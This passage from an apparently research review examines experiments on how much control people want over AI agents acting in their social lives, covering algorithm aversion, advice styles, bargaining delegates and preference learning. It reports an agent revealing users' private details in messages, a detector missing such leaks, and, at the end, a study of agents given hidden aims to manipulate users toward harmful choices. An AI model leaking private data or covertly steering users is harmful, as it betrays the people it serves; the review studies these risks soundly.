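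### Domain, stakes and the size of the offer

The evidence that people are more reluctant to hand over social decisions than financial ones is fairly solid, but only when nothing is at stake. Experiments on imagined investing and imagined dating defined control in the same way, and having the final say over the algorithm changed ratings by 0.5 points in investing and 1.7 in dating, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Participants in the dating experiment were younger (33 on average, against 41), but that probably doesn't explain a threefold difference.

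However, nobody in these experiments chose a real date, so of the four combinations of domain and stakes, the one closest to a social agent's work is missing. If real consequences make people care less about control, as the investing results might suggest, the effect in dating could shrink too. It could also grow, because people answering a questionnaire can easily underrate how unpleasant an evening with the wrong person is.

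The evidence that real money made control irrelevant is also weaker than it looks. Schaap and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, and the effect of control in imagined investing was smaller than that. A rough calculation from their sums of squares gives an effect of having the final say over the algorithm of about 0.5 points in imagined investing and 0.3 points in paid investing, each plus or minus roughly 0.4. They don't report the direction of the effect in paid investing. If it was the same as in imagined investing, the data don't show whether control stopped mattering or still mattered slightly.

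The stake also changed, from an imagined tenth of participants' monthly income to a pound that the researchers had just given them to invest. Few people would bother to guard that pound, so the result may not hold for larger sums. Someone who lets software invest £1 might still want to approve a transfer of £300.

The ranking of control and benefits also depends on the ranges the researchers picked. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, and a difference between 9% and 11% would surely have mattered less. For dating, raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the share of bad matches from one in four to one in twenty. That sounds like a large improvement, but it's unclear what an "accurate" match is or whether participants believed the figure. "Control mattered more than accuracy" therefore means that having a complete final say rather than none mattered more than this improvement. An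 experiment that compared 50% with 99% might well reverse the order.

Another limit is that participants could only lean towards one decision-maker or the other. They couldn't reject both and choose for themselves, as most people do when they look for a date. Schaap and colleagues suggest that the public will adopt such technology quite easily in many areas, because people often accepted less control in exchange for benefits. That may be right for investing, where many people already use a fund manager. But someone who slightly preferred a matchmaker that gave them no final say over another matchmaker might have said they wanted neither, if asked.

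One explanation for why the final say would matter more in dating is that the choice of a partner reflects something about the person choosing, which is Scanlon's representational reason. Another, purely practical explanation is that most people can look at a proposed date and spot at least some of the clearly unsuitable matches, whereas an amateur who vetoes an investment is about as likely to reject a good one as a bad one.

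The dating data partly test these two explanations. If participants wanted the final say only to catch bad matches, they should have valued it far more with the 75% accurate matchmaker, who gets five times as many matches wrong as the better one. Schaap and colleagues found no significant interaction between accuracy and having the final say, for either the algorithm or the human expert. People seem to have wanted the final say over an excellent matchmaker nearly as much as over a mediocre one, which fits the representational explanation better. This is only weak evidence, because with about thirteen people in each of the sixteen groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

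### Algorithm aversion and very small amounts of control

The idea that a little control makes people accept automated decisions comes from research on forecasting. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that most people were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. People who had watched it make mistakes were far more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. One explanation, which they take from earlier work, is that people expect an algorithm to keep making errors but think a human could in principle get everything right.

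A year later, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its estimates. Participants estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own estimates or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5. Among 288 people in a university laboratory, only 32% chose the model when they could not change its estimates. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73% did. Those who could adjust the estimates also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

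The next experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, and participants who could change estimates by two changed them by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared much less about how much.

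These results weaken the case for treating acceptance as a sign that users have enough control. A designer who only wants acceptance could get it by offering very little control. For example, a social agent might decide by itself whether the user goes to Maya's dinner and let the user choose only between replying "Can't wait!" and "Looking forward to it!". Going by these results, many people might accept that. But the forecasters were trying to improve a number and earn a bonus, and they didn't know the students. Users may be harder to satisfy when the decision is about their own plans.

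Dietvorst and colleagues also had 818 people online make ten forecasts by an assigned method, told them how they had done, and then let them choose a method for ten more. People who had to use the model's estimates unchanged were less satisfied than people who could adjust them, but those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. For the second ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the estimates chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had never had that option.

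For social agents, this suggests that a period of approving and editing drafts might make users more willing to hand over decisions later. Dietvorst and colleagues point out another possible reason for the difference. People who had to use the model's estimates made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how badly they might have done and may have overrated themselves. Users mostly don't get that kind of feedback in social life, because nobody scores how well they handled an invitation.

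Limiting adjustments also reduced errors. In the second round, people who could change the model's estimates by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own methods, which makes these differences harder to interpret, but being offered the limited version instead of the unlimited one also led to smaller errors. This result won't carry over directly to messages, because the model had a better record than the participants at a task with a right answer, whereas a user who rewrites a reply to a friend often knows something that the agent doesn't.

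Later researchers have criticised the idea that people are generally averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued nearly the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point to older experiments in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes. Schaap and colleagues add that some of the studies used to support algorithm aversion told participants less about the algorithm's abilities than about the human's. They suggest no longer using the term for a general phenomenon, but note that the best-known studies mostly showed reluctance under particular conditions and often didn't claim more.

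The experiments probably disagree partly because they cover different kinds of decisions. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation. Forecasting test scores or share prices can meet both conditions, but choosing a date or deciding whether a tired person should go out on Friday will often seem to need personalisation, however capable the AI is. This fits the slight preference for a human matchmaker in hypothetical dating scenarios.

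The finding about control has held up better than the label. Schaap and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect control to matter. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to be able to adjust forecasts made by an earlier, non-expert participant. As in imagined dating, people wanted some control whether they were relying on a person or a machine.

Dietvorst's forecasters also worked for money, yet control made a large difference to them. Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Forecasters who rejected the model had to do the work themselves, while in paid investing the alternative to the algorithm was another decision-maker. Adjusting a forecast also gives people a chance to improve it, or at least to feel that they have, whereas an "ABORT!" button only lets them drop out. If the kind of control is the reason, an agent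 that lets its user edit a draft should win more acceptance than one with only "send" and "cancel", although neither group of researchers tested that.

### Options from an AI, recommendations from a person

People can keep the final say with or without advice, and how much advice they want seems to depend on who gives it. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026) asked members of the public about four designs for an expert adviser, in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They favoured "complete agency" (information without a recommendation) from an AI and "guided agency" (information with a recommendation) from a human expert.

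On this evidence, a social agent should tell the user that Friday is free and that Maya has invited them twice before, without recommending an answer. But much depends on how the AI presents itself. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research, which found that people were more likely to follow advice from a human, such as a romantic partner, than from an AI, but that the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human-like. Users might therefore accept recommendations from an agent that chats in a friendly voice and knows their friends by name, even if they would reject them from a plainer one, and this would also make users easier to steer.

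Experiments with human advisers suggest that people could think less of an agent that only gives them the facts. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. They compared advisers who made a recommendation with advisers who explained the options and left the choice to the advisee. The paper calls the first group "paternalistic", but they only made recommendations such as "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A". The advisee still made the decision, so the experiments don't show that people want to give up the final say.

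They do show that people can think less of an adviser who leaves a choice to them. In the simplest experiment, 196 people in Chicago's parks imagined that they couldn't decide between two medical procedures and had asked their doctor what to do. On seven-point scales, they rated a doctor who made a recommendation higher than one who left the choice to them, both for competence (5.08 against 4.68) and for helpfulness (4.58 against 4.04). They rated the two doctors as equally ethical. In a later experiment, participants saw both kinds of doctor side by side, and 67.5% preferred the one who made a recommendation, while 32.5% preferred the other.

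Kassirer and colleagues tested whether advisers who held back a recommendation were rated less helpful because they seemed lazy. They had some advisers take the participant through similar cases and the choices that earlier advisees had made. The extra effort improved ratings for all advisers and narrowed the gap in helpfulness, but didn't close it. Whether the participant had asked for a recommendation also made no significant difference. In the experiment on extra effort, about 92% of the participants who got a recommendation said they would follow it. When two options seem equally good, a recommendation may well decide between them, so an adviser can have nearly all of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over a decision that formally belongs to someone else.

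In Kassirer and colleagues' last experiment, which used real prizes, people preferred a recommendation only when they found the choice hard. The 805 participants chose between two raffles, with possible earnings between $0.38 and $10.50, after hearing from a fictitious raffle expert. They then set the expert's wage at anything from 0 to 10 cents. On average, recommending a raffle made no difference to the wage. The researchers had also measured how hard each participant found the choice before the advice arrived. In their regression, an expert who recommended a raffle earned about one cent more than one who didn't when the choice felt as hard as the scale allowed, and a little under one cent less when it felt easy. Winning or losing afterwards didn't change these judgements.

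The effect was small and involved a small sum, but it suggests that an agent should offer an opinion on hard decisions and not on easy ones. If the user obviously wants to go to Maya's, a recommendation adds nothing and may annoy them. If two friends have invited the user for the same evening and the user is struggling to choose, a neutral list of pros and cons may seem useless. This is consistent with self-determination theory, which holds that a user can accept a suggestion and still act autonomously.

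However, Kassirer and colleagues tested only human experts, and Wiesenfeld and Nov found that people want something different from an AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this difference persists in an actual conversation. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. The chatbots stated their opinions and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, yet participants judged them more rational, trustworthy and convincing, though also more sycophantic. People who ask for "just the facts" in a scenario may therefore be quite happy with an opinionated AI when they talk to one.

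### From a described agent to one in daily use

Wiesenfeld and Nov point to a puzzle in their own results, in another passage that the blog post quotes. Their participants overwhelmingly preferred designs that kept the decision with the user, yet many people use AI agents that make decisions for them. Perhaps the people who answer such questions aren't the people who use agents, or perhaps they don't know what they want. A simpler explanation is that keeping the final say took almost no effort in the scenarios. Schaap's investors had to press one button, once. These experiments therefore measure how much people value control before they have had to exercise it repeatedly. Someone with forty messages a day would have to attend to each one, and might sincerely want the final say at first but switch it off within days.

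People's preferences about advice also only partly predict their preferences about delegation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants compared advice from three AI advisers, then used those impressions to choose among them for new tasks, without seeing how the advisers would handle them. When the new tasks gave the AI more autonomy, participants' preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommended decisions matched their own values. This makes sense because users can ignore bad advice from an agent whose aims differ from theirs, but they bear the consequences when it acts for them.

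There is a similar gap between how people judge advice and whether they act on it. The American Marketing Association's research note *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that divides studies by whether participants evaluated advice as bystanders or had to decide whether to follow it. The strong preference for human advice appeared among those who had to decide. Cheung's participants rated the AI more highly but then donated about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. The two results differ on whether people favour AI, but both suggest that a rating is weak evidence of what someone will do. Schaap and colleagues cite a similar result from forecasting, where people's stated preference for human advice didn't predict whether they used it.

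An experiment that only describes the options can hold accuracy equal by telling participants that a human and an algorithm are both 95% accurate. An experiment with a working agent can't do this, because an agent that asks more often will also make fewer unsupervised mistakes. The dating result, despite its limits, is therefore good evidence that people value control over social decisions for reasons beyond the practical results.

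But nobody can tell a user that an agent will be right about 95% of their invitations. The user has to learn how accurate it is by watching what it does, and Dietvorst's 2015 experiment suggests that seeing mistakes puts people off. The descriptions also leave out the other party. In imagined dating, the match an algorithm picks never replies and has no view on whether a person or a program did the choosing. A user who accepts a matchmaker without having a final say in a hypothetical scenario might feel differently when a stranger is already waiting at the restaurant, which is one reason to look at experiments where a working agent deals with other people.

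## Experiments in which an agent acts for people among other people

Two experiments come closest to what a social agent does. In one, an agent wrote messages for people using their real personal details, but software played the colleagues and relatives who received them. In the other, people could let an agent bargain for them with two real people, but only over coloured chips whose value the experimenters had fixed. Neither experiment put participants' friendships at stake.

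### An agent that knows its user's secrets

The messaging experiment comes from *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Autonomy Matters*. Its 450 American participants first gave the researchers a few ordinary facts, such as what they had done at work that week, and three things they didn't want the others in the conversation to know. The form gave examples such as a therapist appointment, credit card debt, or a dinner to make up with a partner after an argument. The agent then wrote five messages in the participant's name, either to two colleagues in the work meeting or to two relatives in the family travel discussion.

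The script's questions were effective at drawing out secrets. A colleague opened the meeting by asking whether anything fun or stressful was happening outside work, and an aunt asked whether everyone could stretch the budget. A person with money trouble would probably answer vaguely, but the agent had instructions to answer from the participant's notes and calendar and to ask no questions of its own. When it had access to everything, it made at least one disclosure for every participant, and 2.4 on average.

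The researchers also varied whether the agent had all of the participant's details, only the ordinary ones, or none. They combined these with three approval settings, in which the agent always asked, never asked, or asked only when a second model detected something sensitive. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants, who afterwards rated their privacy concern, their trust and their willingness to use the agent on seven-point scales. Every version showed warnings about sensitive content, so the approval settings changed whether the agent stopped for an answer, not whether participants were warned.

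Among participants whose agent had access to everything, privacy concern was 0.791 points lower and trust 0.490 points higher if the agent asked only when needed rather than every time. Willingness to use the agent was also 0.674 points higher, but with a standard error of 0.374, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The agent that never asked got about the same ratings on all three measures as the agent that always asked. Zhang and colleagues had predicted, partly from reactance theory, that people would trust a fully autonomous agent less, but the estimated drop in trust was 0.085 points, nowhere near significant. Although the experiment, with 50 people in each group, could have missed a drop of about a third of a point, the result still counts against the idea that each extra approval makes people somewhat more accepting. People with a stronger sense of controlling their own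 lives worried slightly less about their privacy rather than more.

To explain why asking sometimes worked better than asking always, the researchers point to earlier findings that constant approval requests tire people. That seems unlikely here, since five messages aren't enough to tire anyone. Perhaps users can see that an agent recognizes what is private when it stops only at the right message, but not when it stops at every message. This is also a guess, because the warnings would have given users some of the same evidence in every version.

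### When asking less made people more worried

The advantage of asking only when needed depended on the agent having access to private details. When it had no personal data at all, the same design *raised* estimated concern. The regression shows how. Let $A$ be 1 if the agent asked only when needed and 0 if it always asked, and let $N$ be 1 if it had no personal data and 0 if it had everything. For a man of average age without a bachelor's degree, and with average scores on the personality and AI-literacy questions,

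$$\text{concern} = 4.259 - 0.791\,A - 2.068\,N + 1.824\,AN.$$

The last term is an *interaction*, which applies only when both conditions hold. With full data, $N$ is 0, so switching from always asking to asking when needed changes concern by −0.791. Without data, the same switch changes it by −0.791 + 1.824 = +1.033. The other coefficients fill in the remaining combinations:

| What the agent knew | Always asked | Asked when needed | Never asked |
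|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.26 | 3.47 | 4.03 |
| Ordinary facts only | 2.87 | 2.81 | 2.51 |
| Nothing | 2.19 | 3.22 | 2.82 |

The increase of 1.033 is about three standard errors from zero and the decrease of 0.791 is 2.3, by a rough calculation from the reported standard errors. The evidence is therefore slightly stronger that this design worried people in one situation than that it reassured them in another.

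The most likely explanation is that an agent with no secrets to leak had nothing to ask about. It would have sent its messages without stopping, much like the agent that never asked, which also raised estimated concern when it had no secrets (by 0.63 points). Participants would then have given up approval of each message and gained nothing in return. Another possibility is that the ask-when-needed agent did stop, on false alarms, and so made people suspect a leak where there was none. Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it stopped. They replaced participants who received a warning although none of their messages contained anything sensitive, which should have left nobody in this group with a request. But they also write that every participant in the ask-when-needed condition received at least one request.

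Designers can't assume that asking for approval only when it matters is better for every user. Someone whose agent arranges restaurant times and has no embarrassing information may prefer to approve each message, at least when there are only five.

The table also suggests that participants' worry depended more on what information an agent had than on when it asked for approval. They were less worried about an unsupervised agent that didn't have their secrets (2.51) than about one that had them and asked before every message (4.26). Withholding the secrets didn't seem to make the agent less useful either. 89% of participants rated it useful when it had only the ordinary facts, compared with 81% when it had everything. But the script made it easy for an agent to do without the secrets. In the work meeting, a colleague proposes a workshop for the next day, and an agent without information about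 a therapist appointment might well accept. Another colleague then turns out to be busy, so the workshop doesn't take place and the mistaken acceptance has no consequences.

When the agent always asked and had no secrets to reveal, 86% of participants felt in control, compared with 42% when it had access to everything and never asked. The second figure is surprisingly high, since these participants could only watch while the agent gave away things they had just listed as private. The four questions behind these figures all concern personal information: who can get it, what the agent reveals, how it uses the information and what it receives. None covers whether participants felt that they had decided what to say or agree to. A user could therefore score highly on all four even if the agent committed them to something they had not chosen, such as a week in Hawaii with their aunt.

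According to Zhang and colleagues, asking when needed reduced concern by making people feel more in control. It raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale compared with always asking. This explanation is plausible, but participants rated control and concern in the same questionnaire, so people who were less worried for some other reason may have reported more control.

### The leaks that people missed

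Approving an agent's messages protects a user only if the user notices the problem. All 150 participants whose agent had full access saw it write something they had listed as private, but only 94 of them said afterwards that its messages contained any sensitive information. The other 37% apparently missed it, although they had typed the information themselves minutes earlier. Some may have noticed it but decided it wasn't very sensitive in context, since the question asked for their opinion, not whether the agent had repeated an item from their list.

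Of the 65 people who noticed sensitive content and could edit it, 58 removed at least one piece. The weak point was therefore noticing the content, and an extra "send" button does not help people do that.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent that asks when needed makes people better at catching leaks. In the group with that agent, 34 of 50 people noticed sensitive content and 28 removed some. In the group that approved every message, 31 noticed and 30 removed some. With counts this small and this close, there appears to be no difference between the groups. People who removed some sensitive content may also have left some in, because the agent produced so many disclosures.

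A more serious limitation is how the researchers handled the detector's failures. They replaced 14 participants in the ask-when-needed condition. For three, the detector had raised only false alarms. For the other eleven, it had missed real disclosures and never given a correct warning. Replacing them makes sense if the aim is to learn how people react to an agent that asks at the right moment. But the results then exclude failures that users of a real product would experience. The eleven had the worst of these, because the agent was supposed to ask about sensitive messages and sent them without asking.

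Nearly all of the eleven must have been in the full-access group, because the other agents had no secrets to leak. That would be 11 out of about 61 people, or 18%. If they had stayed in and been as worried as people whose agent never asked, average concern in the group would have been about 3.57 instead of 3.47, and asking when needed would still have looked clearly better than always asking. If they had all given the maximum rating of 7, the average would have been about 4.11, and most of the advantage would have disappeared. The true average is probably between these two figures. The reported benefit therefore applies to asking when needed with a detector that works at least once, and nobody yet knows how many failures users will tolerate.

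### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players had private values for the colours and took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two players privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one of them, picked at random, got the trade. Each game lasted nine turns. Players received $10 plus a bonus that depended on how much value they had gained and averaged $4.50.

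Every group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- The *advisor* suggested a move, which the player could send, change or ignore.
- The *coach* commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

The advisor, delegate and coach all ran on the same model, and players decided each turn whether to use the help. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the advisor for another game, 21% would choose no AI, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. One player who liked the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

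The researchers measured success as a share of the largest total gain possible in each game. In an earlier study with the same rules and pay, groups without AI reached 53.7%. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant ($p = .033$), and it was not after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help ($p = .10$).

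The delegate probably helped, but the evidence is about as strong as one borderline result. Zhu and colleagues find it encouraging that the effect is positive on all their measures, for individuals as well as groups, but these are essentially the same estimate rescaled. The estimated gain per player, 2.8 points, is a third of the group's 8.4. Their estimate for players who used the delegate, 4.3 points, is 2.8 divided by the 64.6% who let it make at least one offer.

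The gap between the most popular help and the most successful help doesn't show how much money people would give up for control, because the experiment's instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. To learn this, players would have had to notice an average gain of about a sixth in a game they had played only once with each kind of help. People who chose the advisor may have thought they were choosing both control and money.

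Players' use of the delegate and the advisor also differed less than their stated preferences. They let the delegate make 48.5% of their offers when it was available, and used the advisor for 54.9% when it was available. No game offered both, so players never chose directly between them, but these figures show little sign of a strong aversion to delegating. Like the imagined daters in Schaap and colleagues' experiments, players said they wanted to keep the final say, but they gave it up about half the time when they had the delegate.

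They used help less often when responding to other players' offers, only 26% to 29% of the time, and their use fell as the game went on. It is fairly easy to decide whether to accept a single trade, but hard to come up with a good one. If people treated their social lives the same way, they would let an agent suggest evenings to Maya but answer her invitations themselves.

### What the "human filter" explains

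Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a *human filter*. The AI proposed larger and more profitable trades than people did, and the delegate sent its offers directly to the other players. With the advisor and the coach, a person decided what to send, and some of that profit was lost. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. They sent the rest unchanged, whether because they agreed or had got used to approving. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after its feedback, and when they responded to someone else's offer, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time.

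This filter exists, but it explains less of the delegate's advantage than the name suggests. The table shows the average value that an accepted trade created for the two players involved, depending on whether the proposer had used the AI:

| Type of help available | Offers made with AI | Offers made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

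Offers that passed through the filter in advisor games were nearly as good as the delegate's, and about as many succeeded (158 against 160). The large difference between the two kinds of game was in the offers that people made by themselves. If those offers had been as good in advisor games as in delegate games, the gap in value per trade would have been about 85% smaller.

It is unclear why people bargained better without help when a delegate was available. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder trades improved the market for everyone. This is possible, because each trade affects everyone's options, but the advisor games had about as many good AI trades and no such improvement. Players may also have used the two kinds of help at different moments, for example by calling in the delegate only when they were stuck and playing the promising turns themselves. The AI also needed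 more than ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left users of the advisor and coach less time to think. The researchers acknowledge that this delay may have led people to make hasty moves of their own.

The same doubt applies to the gain for unassisted players. People in delegate games who never used the AI for an offer did 21.6% better than players in the earlier study without AI, and slightly better than the delegate's own users. The gain was not significant before correction ($p = .054$) or after it ($p = .16$). These players had also chosen to go without help, perhaps because they were good at the game. Zhu and colleagues make this point too, and note that people who refused the advisor gained nothing. People might be expected to lose when someone else brings an agent, so a real gain would be good news for them. The safest conclusion, though, is that the delegate doesn't seem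 to have exploited the other players.

The researchers suggest a veto window to keep the delegate's benefits while giving users some control, but they haven't tested one. If the filter matters as much as they think, a user who vetoes every bold offer would bring the filter back.

### When the other players know

The researchers didn't tell players in this game who was using AI, so that people would judge each offer on its merits. They warn that the benefits might vanish if everyone knew. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) gives some support to that warning.

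The 2,234 participants also bargained in threes over how to split twelve points. Any two players could strike a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know their own label. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 against £0.88). They were left out of deals slightly more often, but 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave the "Human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

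The comparison most relevant to social agents is between groups who read that the AI acted independently and groups who read that it acted on behalf of a human. If people merely don't mind short-changing a machine, they should treat AI that represents someone better, because a person bears the loss. But the gap was only slightly smaller for this AI, at £0.148 per round compared with £0.160 for independent AI. Godazgar and colleagues found little sign of a difference between the two, though they can't quite rule out a modest one. The gap also showed no clear sign of closing over ten rounds with the same partners.

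An 18% penalty is about as large as the average player's gain from access to the delegate. The two games differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a user who openly sends an agent to bargain could plausibly lose everything the agent's skill brings in. That gives the user a selfish reason to hide the agent, at the expense of the other party, who would like to know. It's less clear how a friend like Maya would react, because the players dividing twelve points were strangers. She might forgive an agent that books a table but be hurt by one that answers a personal question.

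### Why chips are a poor model of friendship

In a bargaining game, the experimenters set how much each chip is worth to each player. The gain or loss from a trade can therefore be calculated, and it makes sense to say that people made a mistake when they changed the AI's offer. Seeing Maya on Friday has no such fixed value, so nobody could show that a user who softened the agent's message to her had lost anything by doing so.

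The scoring also treats fairness as a drawback. The earlier study of people playing without AI found that they liked even swaps of one chip for one chip, which limited their gains. Zhu and colleagues point out that such swaps may build trust, which brings benefits over a longer period than nine turns between strangers. Friends often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one, such as taking turns hosting dinner even if one of them is a much better cook. An agent that maximised the total would have the better cook host every time, which the cook might eventually refuse to do.

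Adding up gains across players would also count an evening that the host loves and the guest merely endures as a success, as long as the total is high enough. Players in the game can protect themselves by declining bad trades, but a guest whose agent has already accepted the invitation can't. In dating, both people have to want the match, so a high total can't make up for one person's lack of interest.

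A chip trade expresses nothing about the person who makes it, so what Scanlon calls the representational reason for choosing doesn't apply. Even so, people wanted to stay involved in the decision, and the advisor was popular. Some just doubted the AI, like the player who wrote "I don't trust AI bots". If the wish for control is this common over chips, it is probably at least as common over replies to friends, but the financial cost of control in a chip game can't show how control would harm or help a friendship.

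### Telling an agent what one wants, or showing it

Outside such a game, the agent first has to learn what its user wants, either from what the user says, as with standing rules, or from what the user has done. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods using lotteries, so its evidence concerns financial risk and involves no other people.

The 267 American participants first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. One simple pair offered a certain $2 or a 50% chance of $4. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and decided whether the agent should get those instructions or the record of their choices. Afterwards, they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave the same new pairs to two agents, one with only the instructions and one with only the record, and counted how often each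 agent's choice matched the participant's. Participants had a financial incentive because they could receive the outcome of a lottery that an agent had chosen for them.

The agent with past choices matched participants 74% of the time and the agent with instructions 71%, a small but reliable difference. Guessing would have matched 50%. Both agents were nearly perfect on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better (99% and 95%), and far worse on hard ones (69% and 67%). Many of the mismatches were therefore close calls, on which participants might not have repeated their own choice either. A mistake on a close call between lotteries matters little. But when two friends have invited the user for the same evening, it can matter a great deal which friend the agent turns down, even if the two evenings are equally attractive.

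Instructions did worse than past choices mainly because people found it hard to describe their own preferences. They could see their earlier choices while writing, but an agent following their instructions reproduced only 70% of those choices. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write instructions from the same choices, the agent reproduced 80%. On new choices, Claude's instructions matched participants 73% of the time, about as well as the past choices themselves, but they were more than six times as long as people's own. Instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own. Giving the agent past choices instead of instructions helped most for people whose choices broke the standard rules of consistency. Among those who broke the rules most often, the estimated match was 67% with past choices and 61% with instructions, while the method made little difference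 for those who never broke them.

Most participants, 61%, chose to hand over their past choices. As a group they were right, but individuals were poor judges of which agent would suit them. About 64% picked one that did at least as well as the other, including ties, where either choice counted as correct. Of those who preferred to give instructions, nearly half would have done better by handing over their past choices. In the first version of the study, with 147 participants, 85% chose the agent they expected to be at least as accurate. So people mostly seem to have wanted the better agent, and those who chose the worse one seem to have misjudged which was better, as players in the chip game may have done.

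Giving Claude both the instructions and the record worked less well than giving it the record alone (72% against 74%). The two sources pointed to different lotteries about a quarter of the time, and in those cases Claude followed the instructions 66% of the time, although they were the poorer guide. In the same cases, GPT-5.4 followed the record 60% of the time. If this carries over to social agents, two users with identical rules and histories could have different replies sent to their friends because their agents run on different models, and neither user would have chosen that.

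For lotteries, treating the record of past choices as the better guide is reasonable, since the aim is to predict the next choice. Ellis and Huang picked this setting partly because it avoids known reasons for people to act against their stated preferences, such as wanting to look good or giving too much weight to the present, both of which are common in social life. Someone who has accepted every invitation for a year out of politeness, and regretted half of them, might tell an agent to start declining. An agent that relied on the record would keep accepting, and by this experiment's standard it would be the more accurate one if the user, deciding alone, would have accepted the next invitation too.

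## Experiments on being steered and noticing it

The agents in the lottery and chip experiments sometimes misjudged people, but nobody had given them a reason to mislead anyone. An agent may have such a reason if its maker earns a fee from restaurants or profits when users rely on it more. It then matters whether users feel steered and whether the agent changes what they choose.

Researchers can measure the feeling of being steered with a questionnaire. Actual steering is harder to measure because it depends on what a person would have chosen otherwise, which nobody can observe, including that person. Experimenters therefore randomly assign different agents to similar groups and compare the groups' choices. A user at home has no comparison group, so they can't check whether their agent has steered them.

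### What makes people feel steered

Before chatbots were in wide use, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight invented but familiar-looking apps. Some participants saw versions that explained each recommendation, and some saw versions with a sign that AI was at work. After each video, all participants rated the user's autonomy and likely reactance on five-point scales.

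A fitness coach scored best, with 3.88 for autonomy and 2.57 for reactance. A social media feed that filtered what the user saw scored worst, with 3.32 and 3.11, though even that reactance score is barely above the middle of the scale. Neither the explanations nor the AI sign made a difference overall. Explaining a route in a navigation app raised perceived autonomy by about half a point, but explaining a thermostat's decisions raised reactance by about a quarter of a point.

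Sankaran and colleagues conclude that people felt freer when an app considered the user's preferences and left enough options. This is plausible, but it rests on written answers about which apps seemed more or less intelligent. The researchers didn't vary the number of options. Participants were also guessing how somebody else would feel. One statement they rated was that the system offered choices "based on the user's true interests", which nobody can tell from a video, so an app that looked attentive while favouring a sponsor would probably have scored well.

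People's sense of control can also fall when they learn more about the software, even if the software stays the same. *Losing Control!* (Finze, Trapp and Haug, 2024) used scenarios to make people more aware that AI can steer them. This awareness reduced their sense of agency, and the loss of agency made them less inclined to use the system. This was a pilot study, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

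### What steering does to choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured actual steering in 233 participants. Each worked through three imagined problems, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

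One agent tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality and ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

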